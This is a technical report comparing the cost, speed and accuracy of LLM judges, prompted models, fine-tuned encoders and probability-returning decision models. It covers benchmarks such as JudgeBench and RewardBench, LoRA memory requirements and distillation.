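| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | $0.51 | 0.87 s |
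| GPT-4.1 | no | $1.95 | 0.58 s |
| GPT-5.2 | yes | $4.19 | 1.68 s |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | $4.81 | 1.44 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | $5.04 | 3.14 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | yes | $5.89 | 2.28 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | $6.09 | 1.74 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | $12.18 | 1.89 s |

Among the GPT models, cost depends mostly on the price per token, and delay depends mostly on whether the model reasons before answering. GPT-4.1 costs five times as much as GPT-4.1 mini but is only 0.03 seconds slower. GPT-5.2, which does reason first, roughly triples the delay. GPT-6 Astra costs almost three times as much as GPT-5.2 but is only 0.2 seconds slower.

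List prices can still be a poor guide to actual cost. GPT-6 Astra's token prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its fee was only twice as high, probably because it used fewer tokens.

The fees are averages over easy and hard items, so they're too low for a workload of only hard ones. When Li and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Astra on pairs that tested only correctness, it cost $16.60 per 1,000, about 36% more than on the mixed panel.

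#### The slowest 5%

A live service must be designed for a judge's slow verdicts as well as its median delay. The slowest 5% of GPT-6 Astra's verdicts took 3.86 seconds or more, about twice its median. Qwen3.6 27B had a similar median, 1.96 seconds, but its slowest 5% took at least 23.2 seconds, partly because some requests hit the hosting service's rate limit and had to be retried. The figures for the slowest 5% are rough, since 5% of 120 judgments is only six.

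Even a judge with a low median delay can stall most long conversations at some point. If it has to approve every reply in a 20-turn conversation, the chance that at least one verdict is among the slowest 5% is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the delays are independent.

Delay matters much less when nobody is waiting, because many judgments can run at once. A million judgments of 1.89 seconds each would take 22 days one after another, but about five hours with 100 running in parallel. At that scale, the provider's rate limit may matter more than the delay. The service that hosted Qwen3.6 allowed 32,000 output tokens per minute, so a million judgments would take 21 hours at 40 tokens each and almost nine days at 400.

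### The price of one more correct verdict

Moving from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5.70 more per 1,000 judgments. On JudgeBench, where the judge often has to solve the problem itself, the move yields 291 more correct verdicts per 1,000, so each extra correct verdict costs about 2 cents. On RewardBench it yields only 38 more, at about 15 cents each.

The same calculation works for each step between the two models, and for the further step to GPT-6 Astra.

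| Change of judge | Extra fee per 1,000 | Price per extra correct verdict, JudgeBench | Price per extra correct verdict, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 | $1.56 | 2.0 cents | 9 cents |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 | $2.25 | 1.3 cents | 17 cents |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.89 | 4.5 cents | 27 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | $6.10 | no gain | no gain |

The RewardBench prices for single steps are very uncertain because the gains are within or close to the margin of error. The mixed panel also distorts the comparison between the two benchmarks. JudgeBench items probably need more reasoning than the average item, so the true price is likely closer to 3 cents than 2 on JudgeBench and somewhat below 15 cents on RewardBench.

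The price of each extra correct verdict also depends on the judge one starts from. Gemini 3 Flash costs 12 cents more per 1,000 judgments than GPT-4.1 mini and is 3 points more accurate on RewardBench, or 0.4 cents per extra correct verdict. Switching from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about 70 cents per extra correct verdict on RewardBench and about 3 cents on JudgeBench.

Whether the extra accuracy is worth paying for depends on how much a mistake costs. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and needs two minutes to check an item, each check costs $1, so paying even 15 cents for a correct verdict saves money if it avoids one check. For a developer who is filtering millions of training examples and loses almost nothing from one bad example, 2 cents may be too much.

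Each additional catch costs much more when the category is rare. Suppose 1% of messages are unsafe, and a stronger judge catches 10 more of every 100 unsafe messages without raising more false alarms. Catching those 10 requires judging 10,000 messages. At an extra $5.70 per 1,000 messages, that costs $57 more, or $5.70 per additional catch.

These prices will soon be out of date. GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did in September. If it is as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses the same number of tokens, the price of each additional correct verdict, compared with GPT-4.1 mini, would fall to about 1 cent on JudgeBench and 7 cents on RewardBench.

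### Is it better to pay for reasoning or for a larger model?

Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 was the best value on JudgeBench, but it changed both the model and whether it reasons. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) separated the two by running GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 4B each with and without reasoning. Qwen3.5 4B has 4 billion parameters and runs on a laptop.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 4B with reasoning | GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 with reasoning |
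|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 65.6% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| LLMBar | 67.3% | 84.7% | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 72.3% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.8% |

On JudgeBench, reasoning improved the small model's accuracy by 18.4 points, almost as much as switching to GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 less, especially on LLMBar, where the model was already close to 90% without it. A small model with reasoning can therefore nearly match a much larger one without it, but the highest accuracy still requires a large model with reasoning.

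The comparison is slightly uneven because Subramanian averaged the no-reasoning results over both answer orders but ran the small model with reasoning in only one. On 26–63% of items, depending on the benchmark, the small model also reached its limit of 4,000 reasoning tokens and had to answer before it finished reasoning. Both differences probably lowered the measured benefit of reasoning, so the true benefit for the small model may be larger.

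The small model needed a lot of time per judgment to achieve its accuracy. A typical judgment took 117 seconds on the laptop, so a million judgments, run one after another, would take about 3.7 years. A data-centre GPU would be much faster, but it would cost money to buy or rent.

Having a small model reason before it answers may cost about as much as getting an immediate verdict from a larger one. If a hosted 4-billion-parameter model had GPT-6 Luna's prices, 4,000 tokens of reasoning would cost 0.2 cents. An immediate verdict on an 800-token request also costs about 0.2 cents at the $2 and $12 per million tokens that Subramanian assumes for GPT-5.6. The larger model would then be the better choice for a live service, since it reaches the same accuracy on JudgeBench without the wait.

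#### Where reasoning adds little

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with and without reasoning. Across JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, reasoning helped most on mathematics and coding, relative to the extra tokens it used. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the examples examined, reasoning was useful when the judge had to check intermediate steps, redundant when the better answer was obvious, and harmful when it led the judge to consider something irrelevant. The benefit also shrank as the models got larger.

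Laddha and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for mathematics. They tested 16 judges with at most 14 billion parameters. Thirteen of these judges could answer either within 10 tokens or after reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 were more accurate when they answered quickly. Phi-4, the best judge overall, scored 89.6% across all subjects with quick answers and 87.2% with reasoning.

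The two results can be explained by a difference in what the judges received. Laddha and colleagues gave every judge the correct answer, so judging a mathematics solution mostly meant comparing two numbers. In the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, the judge had to work out which solution was right. The quick prompt also told judges to look only at the final answer, which is how the researchers determined the correct label, so part of the quick verdicts' advantage may come from that instruction rather than from their brevity.

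The same study's result on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, is harder to explain. Qwen3 4B scored 71.4% with quick verdicts and 94.6% with reasoning, although it had the correct answer there as well. Laddha and colleagues suggest that common-sense questions are hard to settle in ten tokens, but the model may instead have had trouble matching a long written answer to one of the options. Either way, a reference answer doesn't guarantee that a quick verdict will be good enough, and a trial with a few hundred labelled items is a safer guide than the subject of the questions.

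#### Paying for the reasoning once

To grade many answers to the same question, an expensive model can solve the question once, and a cheap model can then compare each answer with that solution. Subramanian tried this with 16 answers per question. When GPT-5.6 reasoned about all 16, a correct answer ranked first 91.2% of the time, at a cost of 8.3 cents per question. When GPT-5.6 instead wrote one short reference answer and the decision model Jev compared each of the 16 answers with it, a correct answer ranked first 90.8% of the time, at a cost of 0.5 cents per question.

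This only works when each question has a single correct answer that can be written down as a reference. If each question has only one or two answers to judge, as in most monitoring, writing the reference makes up most of the cost and the saving largely disappears.

### Cheaper ways to gain accuracy

A better prompt or several cheap verdicts may raise accuracy as much as a more expensive model does. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested both on 1,753 items from RewardBench 2. Each item has four answers. For each answer separately, the judge wrote a short explanation and then gave a score from 1 to 10. The model's built-in reasoning was switched off. The judge was counted as right if the correct answer scored higher than the other three.

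One method tested adds a sentence to the prompt with a criterion for the type of task, such as whether "the steps are correct" for mathematics. Another averages eight scores per answer. Costs in the table are relative to a single score from GPT-5.4.

| Judge | Scores per answer | Criterion added | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | no | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
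| GPT-5.4 | 8 | no | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | no | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Adding the criterion is the cheapest improvement. It raises accuracy by 3 points and costs about a tenth more. GPT-5.4 improved most on mathematics, where its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.2%, but the same criterion lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 68.1%. Because the models responded differently and there were only 183 mathematics items, it's worth testing a criterion on the model that will use it.

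Criteria may help weaker judges more than stronger ones. Subramanian had Claude Haiku 5.5 write a checklist for each question, which cost 16 cents per 1,000 questions. On LLMBar, the checklists raised the accuracy of four weaker decision models by 8 to 17 points but did not significantly improve the five strongest.

Eight scores cost an estimated five times as much as one if the provider charges for the input once and returns eight replies. If the provider requires eight separate requests, the cost would be closer to eight times as much unless caching reduces it. About 70% of the gain came from the first three scores, so three may be better value.

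#### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

Using eight scores added 9.8 points, while repeated votes helped little in the studies described earlier. Ties probably explain much of the difference, because Lail and Markham counted every tie as wrong. GPT-5.4 had ties on 20.4% of items with a single whole-number score per answer, and on 4.5% with eight scores.

If every tie was between the correct answer and one wrong answer, which is the most favourable case for the single score, choosing at random would have raised its accuracy to 81.9% and that of the eight-score average to 83.8%. Averaging would then have gained only about 2 points. The true gain is probably between 2 and 10 points. Repeated scoring is therefore most attractive for a judge that gives coarse scores and has to pick a single winner. A judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe" has no ties to break and will probably gain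 much less.

#### Several scores from a smaller model

Smaller models gained more from repeated scoring. Going from one score to eight raised accuracy by 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano. With eight scores and a criterion, mini matched the accuracy of GPT-5.4 with eight scores and no criterion, at about a quarter of the cost. Nano, the smallest model, only matched the accuracy of a single score from GPT-5.4, at 40% of the price.

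The choice of provider mattered about as much as model size. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate judge in the study, ahead of the larger Sonnet 4.6, and its lead over GPT-5.4 mini was greatest on mathematics and on instructions with exact formatting requirements. Testing a few cheap models from different providers may therefore be a better first step than paying for a larger model from the same provider.

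Adding more techniques didn't keep raising accuracy. Showing GPT-5.4 a scored example raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points when the model gave one score, but by almost nothing when it gave eight. Combining the example, the criterion and scores from two models cost 6.8 times as much as the baseline and reached 82.6% accuracy, slightly below what GPT-5.4 alone reached with the criterion and eight scores.

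Lail and Markham didn't test whether these gains remain when the judge reasons at length. They point out that reasoning also reduces random variation in the scores, so it could replace repeated scoring, at a higher price per request. Averaging eight scores from a reasoning judge would therefore probably bring a smaller gain than the table shows.

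## When is it better to fine-tune a smaller model, and which models can be fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning a smaller model tends to be better than prompting when the categories follow conventions that are hard to write down, the definitions rarely change, and someone can supply at least a few hundred labelled examples. Prompting is usually better when labelled examples are scarce, the definitions change often, or the category names are self-explanatory. A small fine-tuned model can also be far cheaper per item, although falling API prices have reduced that advantage.

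### What labelled examples teach

Labelled examples show where people actually drew the boundary between two categories, which can differ from what the instructions describe. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, measured how much this matters by replacing the classifiers in 24 published papers with the decision model JEV. They gave JEV each paper's label definitions but no examples. It scored below the original method on 34 of 46 test sets, and they attributed 18 of those shortfalls mainly to a labelling convention that isn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the poster's own group. The label applies to 150 test posts, but JEV interpreted the name literally and assigned it to 85.

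Writing the conventions into the prompt recovers only part of the loss. Šuppa and Kopčan used a search procedure and labelled data to improve JEV's questions, then picked out 65 sentences in the improved versions that state a convention. Adding these sentences to the original questions raised scores by 2.5 points, while the full improved versions raised them by 14.4. The full versions also combine several questions and sometimes show JEV similar labelled examples, so much of what JEV gains from the labels is probably hard to express as a rule.

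A model can also learn from labels how common each category is. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) found that JEV gave "neutral" an average probability of 41% on a set of financial news sentences, of which 59.5% were neutral. Correcting such mismatches can help even if nothing else changes. Šuppa and Kopčan used 400 labelled examples to fit one offset per category, which raised JEV's score from 54.3 to 60.0 on a dataset about the order of events in news stories.

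Learned frequencies become wrong if the classifier is used on a different mix of items. If the share of unsafe messages was r₀ in training and is r₁ in use, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [r₁ / (1 − r₁)] / [r₀ / (1 − r₀)]

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages gives a message a 90% probability of being unsafe, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real messages are unsafe, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. This correction assumes that the classifier was calibrated on its training mix and that the kinds of messages within each category are the same in real use as in training.

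Trained classifiers don't seem unusually sensitive to changes in category frequencies. Iqbal and colleagues simulated 2,000 moderate changes on each of five datasets. On average, calibration error grew by at most one point more for JEV than for DeBERTa-v3-large, a trained encoder, so the trained model was if anything slightly more stable.

Third, labels provide a usable probability scale. In one of Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, fitting a single temperature on 400 labelled items cut JEV's calibration error from 20.6 points to 4.8. But training a classifier doesn't guarantee good probabilities. With 2,500 labels spread over 150 categories, DeBERTa was right 82% of the time but its average confidence was 32%, probably because its training stopped too early.

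### Trained classifiers against prompted models

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three BERT-family encoders, trained on four well-known public datasets, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The LLMs received the list of labels, with or without a few examples. The table shows the best encoder result and the best LLM result, measured by F1 averaged across categories.

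| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Best encoder | Best prompted LLM | Encoder cost per million | LLM cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: is a film review positive? | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $33 | $2,120 |
| SST-2: is a phrase positive? | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $8 | $600 |
| AG News: four news topics | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $10 | about $440 |
| DBPedia: 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | about $750 |

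The encoders match or beat the LLMs on three of the four datasets at roughly a fiftieth to a hundredth of the cost. On the fourth, film reviews, the LLM scores 1.7 points higher. Most of the LLM's cost there is avoidable, since Claude scored almost the same without examples in the prompt, at $1,175 per million.

Valdes Gonzalez also says the encoders are one to two orders of magnitude faster, but the measured difference is smaller. On the three datasets with short texts, the encoders typically answered in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and Claude in 1.0 to 1.4 seconds. On film reviews, GPT-4o was faster, at 0.34 seconds, than BERT (0.48) or RoBERTa (0.62), which ran on two virtual processors without a GPU.

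The cost comparison is also already out of date, and an encoder is no longer automatically the cheaper option for simple categories and short texts. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, the tokens GPT-4o used would cost about $34 per million film reviews and $8 per million SST-2 phrases, almost exactly what the best encoders cost. However, Luna may be less accurate than the models in the table and may need more tokens for its reply.

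#### A company's own categories

The strongest result for training comes from Thumbtack, a marketplace for home services. In *Beyond the Hype*, Kokkodis, Demsyn-Jones and Raghavan (2025) trained a small classifier to predict which kind of professional a customer needs, such as a handyman or a bathroom remodeler. Its inputs were embeddings (lists of numbers that represent content) of the customer's text and photos. This is cheaper than fine-tuning a language model because the model that produces the embeddings doesn't need to be retrained.

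The classifier was 49.5% more accurate than the best prompt. That figure seems to be relative, so it would mean a rise from 50% to about 75%. The classifier was also 81 times faster on text, 14 times faster on images and up to ten times cheaper. Its probabilities were well calibrated, while the prompted models' scores carried little information. Thumbtack then deployed a version of it, and the results of a live test with customers were consistent with the earlier measurements.

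Kokkodis and colleagues argue that public datasets mostly follow public definitions, which an LLM has learned from its training text, whereas a company's categories often don't. For example, which jobs count as handyman work on Thumbtack depends on how Thumbtack and its customers use the term. The three researchers work for Thumbtack. They tested models that are no longer current, so the size of the gap may have changed, but a newer model's training text would still lack unpublished conventions.

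#### Where prompting wins

In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) compared nine prompted LLMs with encoders already trained for the same tasks. The 14 test sets cover sentiment, topic and genre in English and five South Slavic languages. GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.3 and GPT-4o 2.4, ahead of the encoders at 3.2. On the three English sets, the encoders' average rank was worse, at 4.7.

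The LLMs did best on the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, where even an encoder trained on 13,000 labelled sentences did no better than they did. The encoders beat most of the LLMs on topic and genre, for which annotators follow detailed guidelines. This fits Šuppa and Kopčan's results, where JEV matched only 4 of the 38 methods trained on the dataset's own labels but all 8 of the others. The encoders' lead on South Slavic genres may be overstated, because the people who built those datasets removed the harder texts.

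When a fine-tuned smaller model and a prompted LLM perform similarly, the prompt can determine which scores higher. In Kostina and colleagues' job-review task, GPT-4 Turbo scored between 80.2 and 87.6 across ten prompts, while RoBERTa scored 83.8. On 214 real and fake news articles, RoBERTa scored 93.0 and GPT-4 Turbo at most 83.7, but Llama 3 70B reached 94.4 with its best prompt. Choosing the best of ten prompts on the same items used for scoring somewhat overstates the LLMs' performance.

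#### Do old public benchmarks favour either side?

Old benchmarks can inflate the scores of both LLMs and trained encoders. An LLM may have seen the test items during its training. A trained encoder gets thousands of labels from the same source as the test items, so it can learn that source's quirks, including the annotators' habitual mistakes. For example, an AG News article about a software company's profits could reasonably count as business or technology. The encoder can learn how such articles are usually labelled from the 120,000 training examples, while the LLM is given only the topic names.

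Ten of the 14 test sets that Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues used are unpublished, so the LLMs can't have succeeded only by memorising test items. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many tasks that looked hard to solve by prompting, so the share of failures they found is probably higher than in a random sample of papers.

### How many labels does a trained model need?

Iqbal and colleagues trained two models, DeBERTa and Qwen3.5 4B, on increasing numbers of labels until they clearly outperformed JEV, which was given no labels. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B, a small LLM, with QLoRA, a method that saves memory.

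| Task | Categories | JEV's F1 without labels | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels Qwen3.5 4B needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain: hate speech | 3 | 51.4 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial news sentiment | 3 | 75.2 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6: types of question | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64: user requests | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150: user requests | 150 | 97.8 | more than 14,939 | 500–2,500, narrowly |

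More categories leave fewer labels for each one. JEV also leaves less room for improvement on the last three tasks, and the results don't show how much each explanation contributes. With 100 labels, 50 of CLINC150's 150 categories had no training example, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below JEV. Qwen3.5 4B was only 2.6 points below, because it could use the category names even before training. For tasks with many categories, adapting an LLM therefore takes far fewer labels than training an encoder.

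These numbers exclude the separate, larger labelled set that Iqbal and colleagues used to choose the training settings. When they instead reserved a fifth of each budget for this, DeBERTa's ranges stayed the same, but Qwen3.5 4B only matched JEV on CLINC150. On the two request datasets, every model chose among just 18–22 options from the correct group, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

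Šuppa and Kopčan took 13 cases where JEV had fallen short and tested how much of the gap between a prompt and a fully trained classifier could be closed with 500 labels.

| Method | Median share of the gap closed | Typical effort |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating JEV's probabilities | 23% | $0.04 |
| Optimising JEV's questions | 72% | $1.66 |
| Training an encoder | 59% | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8 27B with LoRA | 97% | 1.03 GPU-hours |

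The fine-tuned LLM was the most accurate, beating the optimised questions by an average of 3.7 points. It matched or beat the original paper's method in 6 of the 13 cases, even though the original methods had used the full training sets. But each case had only one training run, and eight of the cases were chosen because unwritten conventions had caused large gaps, which is where labels should help most.

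The labels cost much more than the training. Most of these methods needed 876 to 1,500 labels, including those used to choose between versions. At the $1 per item assumed earlier for a reviewer's time, the labels cost roughly $900 to $1,500, while an hour on a rented GPU costs a few dollars.

How soon fine-tuning pays off depends on the price of the model it replaces. If 1,000 labels produce an encoder that costs $33 per million items, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol, at $6,090 per million, recovers the $1,000 after about 165,000 items. Replacing GPT-6 Luna, at $100 per million, recovers it after about 15 million.

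#### With only a few labels

A handful of labelled examples is more useful in a prompt than for fine-tuning. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) found that prompts with even one example did much better than prompts with none, and that examples beyond the first few added little. It recommends choosing examples that resemble the text being classified. With such examples, prompted models came close to conventionally trained classifiers but usually didn't beat them.

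For qualities that come in degrees, a model can learn more efficiently from labelled comparisons than from labelled scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) covers tasks such as rating how much a politician is grandstanding. On the grandstanding dataset, DeBERTa trained on 500 labelled pairs ranked texts better than the best prompt did, although it needed more pairs to predict the scores themselves as accurately. Training directly on scores used the data less efficiently and gave erratic results.

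### What specialised training can lose

Fine-tuning that improves a model on its training task may make it worse at others. Nimble 9B is a decision model that consists of Qwen3.5 9B plus a small set of weights trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. Iqbal and colleagues tested both models on the same items. Nimble was better calibrated on user requests, but its F1 on financial news was 12 points lower. It labelled 285 of 565 neutral sentences as positive, compared with 159 for Qwen.

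The loss may have occurred because the synthetic examples reflected a different idea of good news from the dataset, which takes an investor's point of view. More generic prompts reduced the loss to 6–8 points. A later version of Nimble, whose training data included public TREC questions, scored 96.3 on TREC-6, up from 87.2, so performance seems to depend heavily on whether the training data resemble the task.

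Subramanian ran a similar test on Kev 4B, a decision model made from Qwen3.5 4B Base, which hasn't had instruction tuning. The last column adds the ordinary chat version of Qwen3.5 4B, answering without reasoning.

| Test | Base version | Kev 4B | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar: pick the better of two answers | 49.9% | 71.8% | 67.3% |
| RewardBench 2: pick the best of four answers | 60.7% | 57.3% | 72.3% |

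Decision training added 21.9 points on LLMBar, but the base version was guessing there, and general chat training produced nearly the same improvement. On four-way selection, Kev is 15 points behind the chat version, and decision training added nothing except when Subramanian asked a list of yes-or-no questions about each answer separately. Kev did much better with those questions, reaching 71.0% compared with 58.7% for the base version.

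Kev improved most clearly in calibration, where its error fell from 20.4 points to 5.8. Its training data included no human preferences between answers, so a model trained specifically as a judge might have improved more.

#### When the policy changes

A policy is easy to change in a prompt, and the judges that Weng and colleagues tested did follow such a change. An encoder has no instructions to edit, so if a forum decides to allow slurs quoted in news reports, an encoder trained on the old policy will keep flagging them until someone finds examples, relabels them and retrains it.

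When a policy changes, only the affected labels need revision, but finding them may require rereading every example in the category. Relabeling 1,000 examples every month at $1 each costs $12,000 a year, more than many users would spend on a prompted judge. A fine-tuned LLM still takes a prompt and may follow small changes to it, but training on a single fixed policy does little to teach it to use the policy's wording, so it needs testing after each change.

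### Why larger models are harder to fine-tune

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the standard method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how to change it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that small changes don't get lost in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the usual training algorithm, Adam, keeps for each weight

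An encoder with 0.4 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 GB of memory, which fits on a gaming graphics card. A model with 8 billion needs 128 GB, more than a data-centre GPU with 80 GB can hold. The texts being processed take up more.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition. A language model consists largely of matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and uses

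W + BA

in place of W. This adds r × (d + k) trainable numbers instead of d × k. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, that is 131,072 instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The frozen weights need no gradients or running averages, so they take only 2 bytes each. QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to about half a byte each.

The table assumes that the additions amount to 0.5% of the model's parameters.

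| Parameters | Full training | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 17 GB | 5 GB |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 146 GB | 41 GB |
| 1 trillion | 16,000 GB | 2,080 GB | 580 GB |

Full training of the largest model would fill the memory of 200 GPUs with 80 GB each before it processed any text, and LoRA would still fill 26. Splitting a model over that many GPUs requires specialised software and fast connections between them. LoRA training of a 27-billion-parameter model fits on one of these GPUs. Šuppa and Kopčan measured peak memory use of 56.4 GiB (about 61 GB) for Qwen3.8 27B, including 54 GB for the frozen weights. Full training of the same model would need about 430 GB.

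#### Hosting the result

Someone also has to keep the trained model running. A provider can spread the cost of running a standard model over all its customers, but a fully fine-tuned model usually serves only one customer and occupies memory even when no requests arrive.

Running a small encoder all the time costs only about $140 a month for two virtual processors and 2 GB of memory, at the prices Valdes Gonzalez used. A 27-billion-parameter model needs an 80 GB GPU. At $3 an hour, renting one costs about $2,200 a month, which would pay for 360,000 judgments by GPT-5.6 Sol or 22 million by GPT-6 Luna. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 such GPUs just to hold its weights, at about $55,000 a month.

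LoRA can also reduce this cost, because several customers can share one copy of the original weights. Under the assumption above, each customer's additions to a 27-billion-parameter model would take up only about 270 MB.

### Which models can be fine-tuned now?

Fine-tuning is becoming less available for closed models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start new training jobs since 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, the same has applied to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

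Existing fine-tuned OpenAI models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI has scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026. The suggested replacements are standard models such as GPT-5.4 nano, so customers lose the gains from fine-tuning. Anyone with a fine-tuned OpenAI judge would be wise to keep the labelled data, which can be used to train another model.

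The weights of Claude and Gemini aren't public, so customers can fine-tune these models only through a service run by the developer or a cloud partner, and only while that service is offered.

Open-weight models don't have this problem, because users can download them and keep a copy. The models that did well in the comparisons above include encoders such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, as well as Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen3.8 27B has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but some other open-weight models have more restrictive licences. Subramanian notes that organisations with more than $10 million in revenue need a separate agreement to use the decision model GLiDE commercially, even internally.

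In practice, the strongest models can only be prompted, so a trained classifier will usually start from a weaker one. Starting from a weaker model matters little when the task is hard because it depends on an unwritten convention, but it matters more when the judge has to solve a problem to reach its verdict, since a few hundred labels can't teach a small model general mathematics or programming.

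### Training on a stronger model's labels

When people can't label enough examples, a strong LLM can label them instead, and a small model can then be trained on those labels. This is a form of distillation, with the strong model called the teacher and the small one the student. GPT-5.6 Sol would label 10,000 texts for about $61. Using it to label a million texts would cost $6,090, while a student encoder could label them for $10 to $30.

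Two of the encoders that Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues tested were fine-tuned on news articles or parliamentary speeches that an LLM had labelled by topic. These encoders beat most of the nine LLMs in the comparison, so a smaller model trained on an LLM's labels can be competitive with much larger models on a narrow task.

A student can even correct some of its teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher flips a share ε of yes-or-no labels at random. If the true probability that a text is unsafe is p, the teacher labels it unsafe with probability

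ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

As long as ε is below one half, this exceeds 50% exactly when p does. With enough examples, the student can therefore learn the right boundary from partly wrong labels, but its probabilities will be too close to 50%. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the student learns to give a certainly unsafe text a 90% probability of being unsafe.

A student model can't correct its teacher's systematic mistakes. If the teacher rates every essay one level too low, the student will learn to do the same, and agreement between the two won't reveal the error. Conventions missing from the teacher's prompt will also be missing from its labels, so distillation makes a prompted judge cheaper but doesn't teach the student those conventions, as human labels would have. Measuring the student's accuracy still requires a set labelled by people.

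For rare categories, checking only the teacher's flags is a good compromise. In the earlier message-screening example, the judge flags 590 of 10,000 messages, but only 95 of those are unsafe. A student trained on these labels would therefore get about five false examples of unsafe messages for every correct one. A person who reviews the 590 flags can remove all 495 false alarms, leaving 95 correct examples and only 5 unsafe messages among the 9,905 labelled safe.

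## Can a model that returns only probabilities replace a judge that writes text?

A decision model, which returns only probabilities, can often replace an LLM judge that answers immediately, and it usually costs much less. When the verdict requires reasoning, it is a poor replacement for a judge that reasons before answering, unless a stronger model supplies a correct answer to compare with.

### From a question to a probability

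A request contains the text to judge, which vendors call the state, and one or more questions with their permitted answers. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines the output as a probability distribution over those answers, computed in one forward pass (a single run of the input through the network).

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a request to JEV about a customer-support ticket. The customer's third payout that week has failed, and they have to pay two contractors by Friday. The request uses all three of JEV's question types: Choice (picking from a list), Noul (answering yes or no) and Score (placing the text on an ordered scale).

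| Question | Type | Permitted answers | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this ticket? | Choice | billing, technical, account, sales | billing, 97% |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | Noul | yes, no | yes, 89% |
| How frustrated is the customer? | Score | calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated, angry | frustrated, 66% |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Noul | yes, no | no, 93% |

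For the Score question, JEV also returns an expected level, here 2.34. If "calm" counts as 0 and "angry" as 3, the remaining 34% must have gone to "angry", since 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34.

JEV answered all four questions in 0.45 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answers in 1.38 seconds, as text that a program would still have to parse.

An ordinary LLM also reads the request in one forward pass, but it then needs roughly one more pass for every token it writes. A 40-token verdict takes about 40 passes, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning add 2,000 more. A decision model stops after the first pass. One request can also include several questions about the same text, so checking a 1,000-token reply against ten criteria of 50 tokens each takes 1,500 input tokens, compared with 10,500 in ten requests.

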